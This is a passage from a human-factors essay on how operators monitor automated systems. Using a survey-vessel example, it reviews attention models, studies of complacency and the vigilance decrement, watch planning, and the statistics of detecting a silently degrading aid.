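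People who seem to have learned which dials matter may therefore be responding largely to movement. Eisma and colleagues allow that people might learn to rely on expectation after many hours with the same layout, whereas their students had only 60-second trials and the layout kept changing. A survey operator does have those hours, but an error that grows by 3 m a minute is too slow to notice in peripheral vision, and the operator may learn from experience only that the checks find nothing wrong.

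The SEEV model, which Christopher Wickens and others developed, combines these influences. Its name stands for salience (how much something stands out), effort (how hard it is to look at), expectancy (how likely it is to show something new) and value (how much that information matters). Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, gives a version that amounts to:

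tendency to look = salience − effort + (expectancy × value)

Each term also has a weight, which a researcher fits to data. The table applies the formula to the survey operator, with all weights set to 1 and invented ratings from 0 to 3.

| Indication | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sonar image | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Route about to run out | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
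| Position check, in the first weeks | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Position check, after a year without a fault | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | −2 |

The position check has the highest value on the list but the lowest total. This version of the model multiplies expectancy by value, so once the operator has stopped expecting the check to show anything, a manager's reminder of its importance has no effect. In versions that add expectancy and value, the reminder would still have some effect.

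Effort is easier to change. In the 2018 experiment, students looked at the slowest dial about every eight seconds when it was in a corner and the fast dials were in the middle, and about every four seconds when the positions were reversed. Yet they caught only 16% of crossings on the slowest dial when it was in the middle, the lowest figure for any of the 42 dials in the videos. That may reflect the particular signal on that dial, but it is a reason not to treat a look as proof that someone has noticed a crossing.

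### Why sensing and planning compete with watching

An operator cannot read a sonar image and a position check at the same time. Moving the eyes between them takes a fraction of a second, so this conflict alone would not keep an operator from the check for an hour. The other tasks also take up the thinking that a check requires.

In a 1980 experiment that Gawron describes, Wickens and Kessel had people detect failures in a tracking system while doing a second task, either mental arithmetic or more tracking by hand. People watching an autopilot detected failures less well when they also did arithmetic, but the extra tracking did not affect them. For people controlling the system themselves, it was the extra tracking that made detection worse. Wickens and Kessel concluded that watching uses perception and central processing, which arithmetic also needs, while controlling relies more on the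 resources that produce and sense one's own movements.

Most of the survey operator's other work interferes with watching. Reading sonar needs perception, and redrawing a route around a shoal involves holding distances and times in mind, much like mental arithmetic. A designer who replaces joystick control with more planning is therefore replacing a task with one that interferes more with watching.

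### The multiple-task experiments

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and their colleagues ran the best-known experiments on watching automation while busy. In one study, which they summarised in *Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), participants did a tracking task and a fuel-management task by hand. They also dealt with engine malfunctions, either by hand or by watching an automated system that did it. According to Gawron, participants detected 70% of the malfunctions when they handled them by hand and less than 40% when they watched the automation. Pilots detected less than 60%.

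An earlier paper, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, used the same kind of task in 30-minute sessions. For some participants, the automation caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were much worse than the others at detecting malfunctions that the automation missed. When the researchers removed the tracking and fuel tasks, participants detected these malfunctions very well, whether reliability was constant or not.

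The second result is more useful for someone setting up a watch. The same people would pass a test of monitoring alone but fail in the real job, even with the same display and equally reliable automation. We would therefore learn almost nothing about a normal shift from a trial of the survey station in which the operator has only the position checks to look at.

Expectancy explains some of these findings better than others. Gawron reports another experiment in which people detected fewer failures the more reliable the automation was, as SEEV predicts. But some of the participants with constant reliability in the 1993 study had automation that missed many malfunctions throughout, so they had good reason to expect more. People also seem to settle into a way of dividing their attention when conditions stay the same, until a change in reliability disrupts it. The survey vessels' position estimates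 are an extreme case of constant reliability, because they have been right every day for a year.

### Complacency, or a sensible use of time

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews this research and treats complacency as a matter of how operators divide their attention when manual tasks compete with the automated one, as the 1993 results suggest. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. If this account is right, neither reminding operators to be careful nor replacing them with more experienced people who have the same workload will help much.

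Moray and Inagaki argue in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed fault does not prove complacency, because even an ideal monitor with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. To show that an operator checks too rarely, a critic first has to say how often the operator should check.

For the survey vessel, this can be calculated. Let each check take *c* minutes of the operator's time, let faults arrive at an average rate of λ per minute, and let an unnoticed fault cost *L*, also in minutes of work. With a usable window of *W* minutes (45 here) and random checks at an average interval of *m*, the cost per minute is:

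*c*/*m* + λ*L* exp(−*W*/*m*)

The first term is the cost of checking and the second is the expected loss from faults that nobody sees in time. The total is lowest when:

*m* = *W* / ln(λ*LW*/*c*)

Suppose a check takes one minute and a grounding is as bad as losing 100,000 minutes of work, roughly a year for one person. If a vessel drifts once in 1,000 hours of operation, the best check interval is about 10 minutes, and the operator catches 99% of drifts in time. At one drift in 20,000 hours, the best interval is 34 minutes, and even at that interval the operator misses about a quarter of drifts. At one in 100,000 hours, λ*LW*/*c* falls below 1, and never checking loses the least time on average.

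So rare checking can be a rational response to rare failure, but this is a poor defence of most operators, because they have to judge the failure rate from experience, which is a weak guide to rare events. Even if faults occur once every 1,000 hours on average, an operator has a 5% chance of seeing none in 3,000 hours, which is nearly two years of full-time work. An operator who concluded from that record that checking every 34 minutes was enough could be checking at less than a third of the right rate.

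The consequences of a missed check may also differ between the operator and the owner. A missed position check might bring the operator a reprimand, while a neglected sonar image brings an immediate complaint from the client. The operator may then reasonably check the position far less often than the owner needs. The laboratory evidence has the same problem, because a student who misses a malfunction in a simulated engine faces almost no consequences. Parasuraman and Manzey's account is compatible with Moray and Inagaki's objection here. Load and experience determine how often people look, and judging whether that is too seldom requires a calculation.

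### Catching a single failure

Automation that fails many times in an hour gives people some reason to keep looking. Recent experiments in simulated air traffic control come closer to real conditions. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025), 192 participants had to prevent conflicts between aircraft, and their automation failed only once. One form of automation highlighted pairs of aircraft that would conflict or nearly conflict and left the participant to act, while the other resolved the conflicts itself. Some participants had both.

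When the resolving automation failed but the highlighting still worked, participants with both noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than participants with only the resolving automation, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. When both failed together, the miss rate was 15 points higher than with the resolving automation alone. Participants with only the highlighting fared worst when it failed, with a miss rate 42 points higher.

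Bowden and colleagues think that participants relied on the highlighting to choose where to look. In SEEV terms, it made some aircraft more salient and led participants to expect less elsewhere. Software that highlights any survey vessel off its line would have the same effect. But it would use the same false position as the autopilot, so it would leave the affected vessel unmarked, and the operator would check that vessel less often than with no highlighting.

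Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, studied how the operator's condition affects the response. Their 204 participants used similar automation, which missed six of 30 conflicts over three half-hour sessions. The simulation paused every three minutes so that participants could rate their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the automation. They resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was above their own average, which fits the attention account.

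Less expectedly, participants resolved more of the missed conflicts when they trusted the automation more than usual. In an earlier study by the same group, higher trust was associated with slower responses. Griffiths and colleagues say the findings are inconsistent about which states matter, and they call for more research. Until that is settled, asking operators whether they trust the automation is a poor way to find out whether they are checking it.

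### Two people looking at the same thing

A second operator helps only if they sometimes look when the first does not. If two people each checked the vessel every 60 minutes on average, independently of each other, the combined average interval would be 30 minutes and the chance of a look in the window would rise from 53% to 78%. If the second person tended to look only when the first did, the chance would stay near 53%.

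Jarvis measured how airline pilots divide their looking time. Seventeen Boeing 737 crews flew normal arrivals in a full-motion simulator while both pilots wore eye-tracking glasses. The pilots took turns flying and monitoring, with the autopilot on and off. The table gives the average time they spent looking at two instruments during a 375-second segment. The navigation display shows where the aircraft is going.

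| | Autopilot off | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude indicator, pilot flying | 213 s | 48 s |
| Attitude indicator, pilot monitoring | 58 s | 40 s |
| Navigation display, pilot flying | 18 s | 52 s |
| Navigation display, pilot monitoring | 36 s | 50 s |

With the autopilot on, the pilot flying looked at the attitude indicator far less than in manual flight. The monitoring pilot could have made up for this but looked at it less too, and both spent more time on the navigation display. Together they spent about a third as much time looking at the attitude indicator as they did in manual flight.

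The instrument was equally visible and easy to look at in both conditions. Jarvis therefore attributes the change to lower expectancy and value, since the attitude indicator seldom shows anything pilots need to act on while the autopilot is flying. He considers regulators' advice to monitor exactly as in manual flight unrealistic, because pilots would need constant conscious effort to override what they have learned from watching the instrument.

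He also suggests that in some accidents blamed on inadequate monitoring, both pilots may have been monitoring but looking in the same places. The study supports this only indirectly. It compared total looking times and did not report how often both pilots looked at one instrument at the same moment. Nothing failed during the flights, so it also could not show that the pilots would have missed anything. It does show that two people with the same training and displays can neglect the same instrument. A second survey operator would add more if explicitly assigned to check the position rather than watch the sonar images.

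### Measuring the interval

An eye tracker directly records when an operator looks at something. Eisma and colleagues drew a square around each dial, counted a glance when the gaze stayed inside it for at least 40 milliseconds, and merged repeated fixations on the same dial into one glance. The same method would give the time between glances at a position check.

Display logs are cheaper. If the operator has to open a window to see the position check, the software can record each opening. But the extra click adds effort and so may lengthen the interval between checks, an operator can open a window without reading it, and a window left open all day produces a single entry. A written log, in which the operator enters the size of each discrepancy, avoids most of these problems and also makes up for a short memory.

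Operators tend to bunch their checks in quiet periods, so the average interval between checks is not enough to estimate the chance of a check within 45 minutes. A better estimate is the share of all 45-minute stretches in the record that contain at least one check, which doesn't assume that checks are random. An analyst should calculate this share separately for busy and quiet periods, since the overall figure can hide a busy half-shift in which it is barely 50%.

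Repeating the same count each month shows whether operators check less often as the fault-free record grows. If the gaps between checks vary as much as they would if checks came at random, 25 gaps from each of two months are too few to reliably distinguish an average of 20 minutes from one of 30. About 100 from each month are enough, which requires 33 to 50 hours of watch per vessel each month.

Software can also prompt an operator who has gone too long without looking. One condition of the air traffic simulator in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* used an eye tracker to highlight any aircraft that the controller had not looked at for the time it takes to fly 1.5 nautical miles, or about 12 seconds at 450 knots. This limit is based on how far the aircraft moves between looks, and a survey station could base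 its own on how far its position can drift. If the fastest plausible drift were 3 m a minute, a reminder after 20 minutes without a position check would come before the error had grown by more than 60 m.

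## Allowing for long, uneventful watches

An operator may check less often as a watch goes on. Suppose the survey operator checks each vessel's position every 20 minutes on average at the start of a four-hour watch, and every 30 minutes on average by the end. The chance of not looking at all during the 45-minute window, and so missing the drift, doubles from 11% to 22%.

These intervals are only illustrative, but people do tend to detect fewer signals as a long, quiet watch continues. Psychologists have studied this decline, called the vigilance decrement, since the 1940s, mostly with tasks far simpler than supervising four vessels. They still disagree about its cause.

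### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrew spent long flights over the Bay of Biscay watching radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to do well, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his clock test, a pointer moved round a dial in equal steps, and people had to report the occasional double step.

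According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more slowly after that. Across many later experiments, at least half of the final drop in accuracy came in the first 15 minutes, and all of it within 20 to 35 minutes.

Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*).

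A double step in a clock test is over in a moment and can't be detected later, whereas the vessel's drift is still there, and larger, at the next check. A lapse of attention therefore delays the survey operator's detection of the drift, and causes a miss only if it lasts for much of the window. For this reason, the size of the decrement in clock tests is a poor guide to the size of the operator's problem.

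### What makes the decline larger or smaller

People detect a larger share of signals when the signals are frequent, come at regular intervals or always appear in the same place, and a smaller share when the harmless events around them come faster. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) varied the frequency of signals and the pace of events in a simulated cyber-defence job. For 40 minutes, 24 volunteers watched columns of internet addresses and pressed a key when they saw a new entry that matched one already on the screen. The table gives the percentage of matches they caught within three seconds.

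| Updates containing a match | Updates a minute | Minutes 0–10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | 30–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 88 | 96 | 96 | 75 |
| 5% | 16 | 60 | 60 | 58 | 44 |
| 20% | 8 | 96 | 92 | 89 | 80 |
| 20% | 16 | 77 | 78 | 77 | 78 |

Overall, volunteers caught 89% of matches at the slower pace and 66% at the faster one. They caught 83% when matches were common and 72% when they were rare. Detection averaged about 80% for the first half hour, then fell to 69%, a later decline than is usual in the laboratory. The differences between rows in how detection changed over time may be due to chance, because each row describes only six people, and each person in the top row saw only about four matches in ten minutes.

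Making only a few position checks an hour helps the survey operator, but the rarity of signals is a disadvantage. Sawyer and colleagues think real attacks make up far less than 5% of what a cyber-defender sees, and a drifting vessel is probably rare too.

Signals that are brighter, louder or longer-lasting, up to about four seconds, help people keep up their performance. Tasks that require people to remember earlier events are among those most likely to show a real loss of sensitivity. The position check is such a task if the operator has to remember previous discrepancies, which is another reason to keep a written log.

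Training can also help. After several hundred practice trials, people in Fisk and Schneider's study could recognise the targets with little effort, and their performance then stayed steady throughout the session. In other experiments, people trained with frequent signals did better than people trained with rare ones, regardless of how often signals appeared in the test. A survey operator could get similar practice from simulated drifts, since real ones are too rare to learn from.

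### Less sensitive, stricter or not looking

Someone who reports fewer signals late in a watch may have become less sensitive to them or adopted a stricter criterion for reporting them. False alarms help distinguish the two, because they rise when sensitivity drops and fall when the criterion becomes stricter.

In 1963, two pairs of researchers applied this reasoning and reached different conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people became stricter, although detections did not fall during their experiment. Jane Mackworth and Taylor asked people to spot brief pauses in a moving clock hand and found that sensitivity fell. Broadbent and Gregory ran another experiment in 1965, using a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and was sometimes slightly brighter, and again found no loss of sensitivity. A review in the following decade described more than ten studies that found no loss and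 five that found one, all by Mackworth or Taylor with the same clock.

Some researchers reconciled the results by proposing that criterion shifts dominate when events come slowly and that sensitivity falls when they come quickly. More recent work questions how much sensitivity falls even in fast tasks, because people in most vigilance experiments make very few false alarms. *Beyond detection rate* explains that when false alarms are already close to zero, they cannot fall much further, so a stricter criterion looks the same as lost sensitivity.

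In the survey vessel example, suppose an operator makes 50 checks on healthy vessels and 50 on vessels that are 60 m off, then repeats them all later in the watch. The true d′ is 2 both times, but the operator's threshold rises from 60 m to 75 m. Hits fall from 50% to 31%, and the expected number of false alarms falls from about one to less than one. The operator has roughly a one in four chance of making no false alarms in either set. If that happens, an analyst cannot calculate d′ from the zero rates, and usually substitutes half a false alarm, or 1%, for each. The calculated d′ then falls from 2.3 to 1.8, although the operator's sensitivity has not changed.

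Another possibility, which Klein and Feltmate stress, is that people stop attending some of the time. They may look away, doze or think about something else. If the operator in the example kept the 60 m threshold but ignored a fifth of the checks, hits would fall to 40% and false alarms to 1.8%. The calculated d′ would fall to about 1.8 and the criterion would appear stricter, although the operator judged every check they read exactly as before.

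So the old evidence that sensitivity falls is weaker than it looked, but researchers have not shown that sensitivity never falls. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports a recent argument that much of the decrement comes from changes in effort and motivation, which make people more cautious about responding.

A stricter criterion and less frequent checks would each lower the survey operator's chance of catching the drift, and their effects would add up. If the operator comes to require an error of 120 m instead of 90 m, they cannot recognise the drift until minute 40, which shortens the window to 35 minutes. With checks every 30 minutes, the chance that the operator looks during that window is 69%, compared with 78% at the old threshold. More frequent reminders would not lower the threshold, and lowering it would not help an operator who never opens the display.

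### Exhaustion, boredom or a change of priorities

Resource theory, which Joel Warm and his colleagues developed, holds that watching is hard work and gradually uses up a limited supply of attention. Underload theories hold that watching is too easy, so people become less alert and their minds wander. On a motivational account, people keep comparing the value of watching with that of doing or thinking about something else, and they watch less as watching comes to seem less worthwhile.

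These accounts lead to different predictions for someone with two tasks. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 people follow a moving target in a driving simulator while responding to some stimuli and ignoring others. If watching exhausts people, their performance should fall when stimuli come quickly, and if it underloads them, performance should fall when stimuli come slowly. If people move effort to whichever task seems more worthwhile, one task should improve while the other gets worse, or their readiness to respond should change.

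No single account explained the decline, which depended on both the measure and the pace. Rann and Almor concluded that exhaustion, underload and motivation all contribute. That is plausible, but an explanation with three causes can fit almost any results. Each dual-task session also lasted only about 12 minutes.

*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) tested whether people's minds wander more when they supervise reliable automation. Sixteen participants watched an autopilot steer a simulated aircraft around obstacles in two 50-minute sessions. The autopilot chose the wrong side 40% of the time in one session and 7% in the other. About every two minutes, participants answered a questionnaire about where their attention had been. They trusted the unreliable autopilot less but, contrary to the researchers' prediction, reported thoughts unrelated to the task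 just as often. Such thoughts rose from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. Time on watch seems to have mattered more than trust, so operators who distrust the automation may still stop paying attention to it.

An experiment on feedback gives the motivational account some support. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people did an 18-minute detection task with or without regular reports on how they were doing. Sensitivity fell by a standardised 1.09 without feedback and 0.40 with it. Feedback may have made people care more about the task, but it could also have taught them to recognise the signals. Mackworth urged people on without improving their performance, which suggests that a general wish to do well is not enough.

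### Whether the decline survives in a real job

Hancock argued in 2013 that much of the decrement comes from laboratory conditions, where people typically watch boring displays and have no say in what they do. Real operators may also get more breaks than experimental subjects. Warm and colleagues had argued earlier that automation turns more and more jobs into monitoring, even with well-designed displays, so real work comes to resemble the laboratory.

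Experiments with more complicated tasks partly support each side. Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once and found that performance declined from the first signal. Adams and his colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources of signals and found little or no decline over several hours, but their observers missed signals throughout, so a steady detection rate is not necessarily a good one.

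*Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested conditions closer to a supervisor's. One group did the tracking, fuel and engine tasks from Parasuraman's other experiments, but the automated engine monitor failed only once in 30 minutes. Another group watched only the engine monitor, and a third did a simple visual detection task. With all three flight tasks, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, and the same was true of the simple task. People who watched only the engine monitor did equally well early and late.

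Boredom alone does not easily explain this, since the people who watched only an engine display had less to do than those with three tasks. It also means a survey operator cannot count on sonar and route planning to prevent a decline. But each participant met only one failure, so the experiment could show how many people caught it but not how any one person's performance changed over the session.

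In a longer simulation, the decline came later and depended on the task. For two hours, 131 students supervised four uncrewed aircraft and had some kind of task about every 30 seconds. They had to judge whether software had correctly distinguished enemy tanks from friendly ones, which differed only slightly in shape, and whether it had correctly counted green diamonds on a map. The software was right 60% of the time for some students and 87% for others.

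In the counting task, accuracy dipped at times in the first hour but had mostly recovered in the second. In the tank task with the less reliable software, accuracy was fairly steady for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. Students with the more reliable software had a shorter dip. Resource theory correctly predicts that accuracy should suffer more in the harder task, but it explains the students' low workload ratings and the late recovery less well. Accuracy probably recovered because the students could see on the map that the mission was nearly over, which should not restore an exhausted supply of attention.

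The students also left more images unexamined after the first 45 minutes. The images arrived in a queue and disappeared after 20 or 30 seconds, so the students had a visible reason to act. The survey operator has no such queue for position checks and might neglect them sooner.

There is also some evidence from professionals. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which airline-style automation left pilots free to plan ahead. When the pilots had no task to perform with the system, they tended to think about unrelated matters instead, so the time that automation frees does not necessarily go into monitoring.

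### Measuring the decline in working operators

Attempts to measure vigilance during real work have not produced a dependable warning sign. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reviewed 34 studies and found that both too little and too much work impair controllers. Many of the studies reported that software could classify a controller's state from brain activity, eye movements or heart rate with over 80% accuracy. Most of these studies tested the software on the same few people who had supplied the training data, usually in a simulator. None validated a vigilance prediction model in live operations.

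An eye-tracking experiment suggests that time on watch and time since the last action may have different effects. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, asked 12 volunteers to judge an autopilot's changes to altitude, speed, heading and flaps for about 90 minutes. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. After longer waits, the volunteers responded more slowly and had moved their eyes less. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, but they did not answer more slowly or less accurately.

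A short break halfway through the experiment could have hidden a decline. So could leaving out of the analysis the changes that volunteers did not respond to, which were about a tenth of the total and are the most important cases for a supervisor. Software that used eye movements to predict whether the next response would be slow or fast was right at most 56% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

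Field measurements are similarly inconclusive. In *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026), 38 controllers wore sensors and took a reaction-time test before and after real shifts. The sensor readings suggested lower alertness after the shift, but the change could have been chance, and the group's test scores did not get worse. Controllers have to stop work to take such a test, and that kind of interruption restored performance in Mackworth's experiment, so good scores after a shift do not rule out lapses during it.

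### Planning the watch

**Length.** None of this research supports a single maximum watch length. The clock tests would suggest a limit of about half an hour, but the students with four aircraft lasted 45 minutes before their performance on the harder task declined, and the volunteers with the autopilot showed no decline in 90 minutes. The station's own record of checks, sorted by time into the watch, is a better basis for setting a limit. If the owner wants at least an 85% chance of a check in the 45-minute window, the check interval must stay below about 24 minutes. An interval that lengthens steadily from 20 to 30 minutes over four hours passes that limit after about an hour and a half, so someone else should take over by then.

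Checks at fixed times, no more than 45 minutes apart, would deal more directly with the lengthening intervals between checks, but a tired operator can still accept too large an error at a check.

**Rotation.** The argument for changing operators is mainly that breaks help the person who leaves, and the experiments here did not test rotation itself. The incoming operator may also need time to adjust. Bainbridge's operators needed 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the plant, which would be a sixth to a third of a 90-minute watch. An incoming operator who has not seen the earlier checks may also take an error of 60 m as normal, so they should read the log and check every vessel's position before the outgoing operator leaves.

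**Breaks.** There is better evidence for rest. Besides Mackworth's half-hour break, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which people watched for double steps on a clock while also responding to flashes of light. Interruptions of 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in performance on both tasks. Such short pauses would be easy to arrange, but a survey operator's work already contains many interruptions, so the gain would probably be smaller. Someone else has to watch the vessels during a longer break, because 15 minutes without cover would take up a third of the window.

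**Added activity.** Extra work helps only if it keeps the operator involved in the monitoring. Parsons, Warm and colleagues removed the decline in performance in an uncrewed-aircraft simulation by letting people act against each threat they detected, whereas Molloy and Parasuraman's participants declined despite having two other tasks. The survey operator could usefully predict each position error before opening the check, then record how far off the prediction was. More sonar work would compete with the check. The benefit of predicting errors is inferred from those experiments, and the owner should test whether it shortens the check interval.

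**Night work.** Aich and colleagues' review lists the body clock among the influences on controllers' vigilance, along with workload, time at the position and the passivity that automation brings. It does not give a figure for how much sooner performance falls at night, or show that a particular rotation prevents the decline. Until an owner has such evidence, the cautious course is to plan night watches no longer than day watches and to analyse their check intervals separately. If the night interval begins at 30 minutes, the night operator starts the watch with the 78% chance that the day operator has only at the end.

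## Judging when small signs amount to a fault

The calculations so far assume that an operator who looks at a position check after minute 30 recognises the drift. In practice, people often see a bad reading and decide that it is noise. Suppose each look in the 45-minute window leads to recognition half the time. The chance that the operator recognises the drift is then:

1 − exp(−45 / (2 × check interval))

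| Check interval | Chance of at least one look | Chance of recognising the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 89% |
| 20 minutes | 89% | 68% |
| 30 minutes | 78% | 53% |
| 60 minutes | 53% | 31% |

This formula treats every look as an independent judgement, but an operator who has put one bad reading down to noise may well do the same with the next. If the first judgement determined all the later ones, the chance at a 20-minute interval would be half of 89%, or about 45%, and looking more often could not raise it above 50%.

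### Why noise is usually the right explanation

An operator who blames a single bad reading on noise is usually correct. Suppose a vessel starts to drift once in 1,000 hours of operation. A drift lasts 100 minutes at most before the vessel grounds, so it is drifting for about one minute in 600. If we assume for simplicity that every drifting vessel is 60 m off, a reading of 75 m is e³, or about 20, times as likely on a drifting vessel as on a healthy one. Multiplying odds of 1 to 600 by 20 gives 1 to 30, so after one such reading the chance of a drift is only about 3%.

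The table continues the calculation for an operator who repeats the check straight away and keeps getting 75 m. It also covers a vessel with a better record, which drifts once in 20,000 hours.

| Readings of 75 m | Chance of a drift, if one starts every 1,000 hours | Chance of a drift, if one starts every 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3% | 0.2% |
| Two | 40% | 3% |
| Three | 93% | 40% |
| Four | Over 99% | 93% |

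A good record therefore justifies asking for only a little more evidence. If a vessel drifts a twentieth as often, the operator needs just one extra reading. That takes a minute if they repeat the check at once, and about 20 minutes if they wait for the next routine check. The extra reading should use a different mark, in case the first is charted in the wrong place.

An operator who dismisses a reading and then forgets it will treat the second reading as the first, and again put the chance of a drift at 3%. Four readings that together make a drift almost certain then never lead to a report. Even a 3% chance is worth acting on if the action is quick. If a grounding is valued at 100,000 minutes of work, as before, a 3% chance is an expected loss of about 3,000 minutes, while a repeat check takes one minute.

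### When an aid gets worse without notice

A position error can be measured in metres, but many automated systems produce a stream of outputs that are each either right or wrong. Such a system is faulty when it gets more of them wrong than usual. Silent degradation is a fall in an automated system's reliability that triggers no alert. No single error reveals it, because a healthy system makes the same kinds of error, only less often.

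Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how far an aid's reliability must fall before people report the change. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Each participant worked through 12 scenarios. A training phase of 60 trials, or 100 if necessary, showed them the aid's normal reliability, which was either 75% or 90%. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without notice. The aid's errors were false alarms in some scenarios and missed scratches in others. Participants verified each output and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that the aid had become worse and stayed worse.

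Tan and colleagues then fitted a curve to the share of participants who had pressed the button by a given trial:

chance of a report = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *b* × loss)))

The loss is in percentage points. After 100 trials, *a* is −2.359 and *b* is 0.514 for an aid that started at 90%, and −0.788 and 0.312 for one that started at 75%. The published values for 20, 60 and 100 trials give these chances for a typical participant:

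| Initial reliability | Loss | By trial 20 | By trial 60 | By trial 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 90% | 5 points | 3% | 28% | 55% |
| 90% | 10 points | 14% | 79% | 94% |
| 75% | None | 2% | 14% | 31% |
| 75% | 5 points | 5% | 40% | 68% |
| 75% | 10 points | 14% | 73% | 91% |

The chance of a report reaches 50% at a loss of −*a*/*b*. After 100 trials this threshold was 4.59 points for the aid that started at 90% and 2.52 points for the one that started at 75%. The difference of 2.07 points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 3.23. After 60 trials the thresholds were higher, at 7.12 and 6.44 points, and the difference between them could have been due to chance. After 20 trials the curves give thresholds of 15.67 and 18.16 points, but these are extrapolations, because nobody saw a loss greater than 10 points.

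The threshold is lower for the 75% aid because people often report a failure in it even when there is no loss. By trial 100, a typical participant has a 31% chance of doing so, and a small loss raises that chance to 50%. A 5-point loss raised the chance of a report by 46 points for the 90% aid but only 37 points for the 75% aid, so the lower threshold does not mean that people detect faults better in a worse aid. Tan and colleagues suggest that high early reliability gives people a strong expectation and a stricter criterion for reporting a failure, so they take the first extra errors for random variation. The original analysis of the experiment also found that people were slower but more accurate with the better aid.

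The more accurate aid also gives clearer evidence of a decline, because the same drop in accuracy increases its errors by a larger proportion. Over 100 trials, a fall from 90% to 85% raises the number of errors from 10 to 15, an increase of half, while a fall from 75% to 70% raises it from 25 to 30, an increase of a fifth.

People differed widely in how readily they reported a failure. After a drop from 90% to 85%, the fitted model gives an 89% chance of a report by trial 100 for someone one standard deviation readier to report than the typical participant, and a 16% chance for someone one standard deviation less ready. With no drop, their chances of making a false report are 39% and 1%. An owner who assigns different operators to the day and night watches could therefore have two very different criteria in use without knowing it. The model allowed people to differ only in their overall readiness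 to report, so it cannot show whether some were also better at telling a real drop from chance.

Working operators would probably report a fault later than these participants did. The participants checked every output and knew the aid might fail, and it got worse in eight of their 12 scenarios, whereas a survey operator may go years without a fault. The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis counts each scenario five times (at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials), although the participant pressed the button at most once per scenario.

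### How much evidence the errors contain

People may report a loss of reliability late because they judge poorly or because the errors give little evidence of it. Wald's sequential procedure, the ideal statistical test that Gai adapted for his model of pilots, helps separate these explanations. Suppose we use it to decide whether an aid is right 90% or 85% of the time, with a 5% risk of a wrong answer in either case.

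The degraded aid is 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 times as likely as the healthy one to make an error, so each error adds ln 1.5, or 0.4055, to the running score. It is slightly less likely to give a correct output, so each correct output subtracts 0.0572. About seven correct outputs therefore cancel one error. The test classifies the aid as degraded when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and as healthy when it reaches −2.94.

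If the aid really has fallen to 85%, the score rises on each trial by an average of:

0.15 × 0.4055 − 0.85 × 0.0572 = 0.0122

The test ends at 2.94 in 95% of cases and at −2.94 in 5%, so the average final score is 0.9 × 2.94, or 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.0122 gives an average of about 217 trials. The same method gives the other figures in this table.

| Fall in reliability | Errors per 100 trials, before and after | Average trials the ideal test needs |
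|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 10 and 15 | 217 |
| 90% to 80% | 10 and 20 | 60 |
| 75% to 70% | 25 and 30 | 414 |
| 75% to 65% | 25 and 35 | 107 |

To meet this standard, even the ideal test would usually need more than 100 trials to identify a 5-point loss. The participants could report sooner only by accepting more mistakes.

A fairer comparison for participants is an observer who has the same 100 trials and simply counts errors. If this observer reports a fault at 15 errors or more, they catch 54% of falls from 90% to 85% and raise a false alarm 7% of the time. At 14 errors or more, they catch 65% and raise a false alarm 12% of the time. A typical participant does nearly as well, catching 55% of these falls and raising a false alarm 9% of the time.

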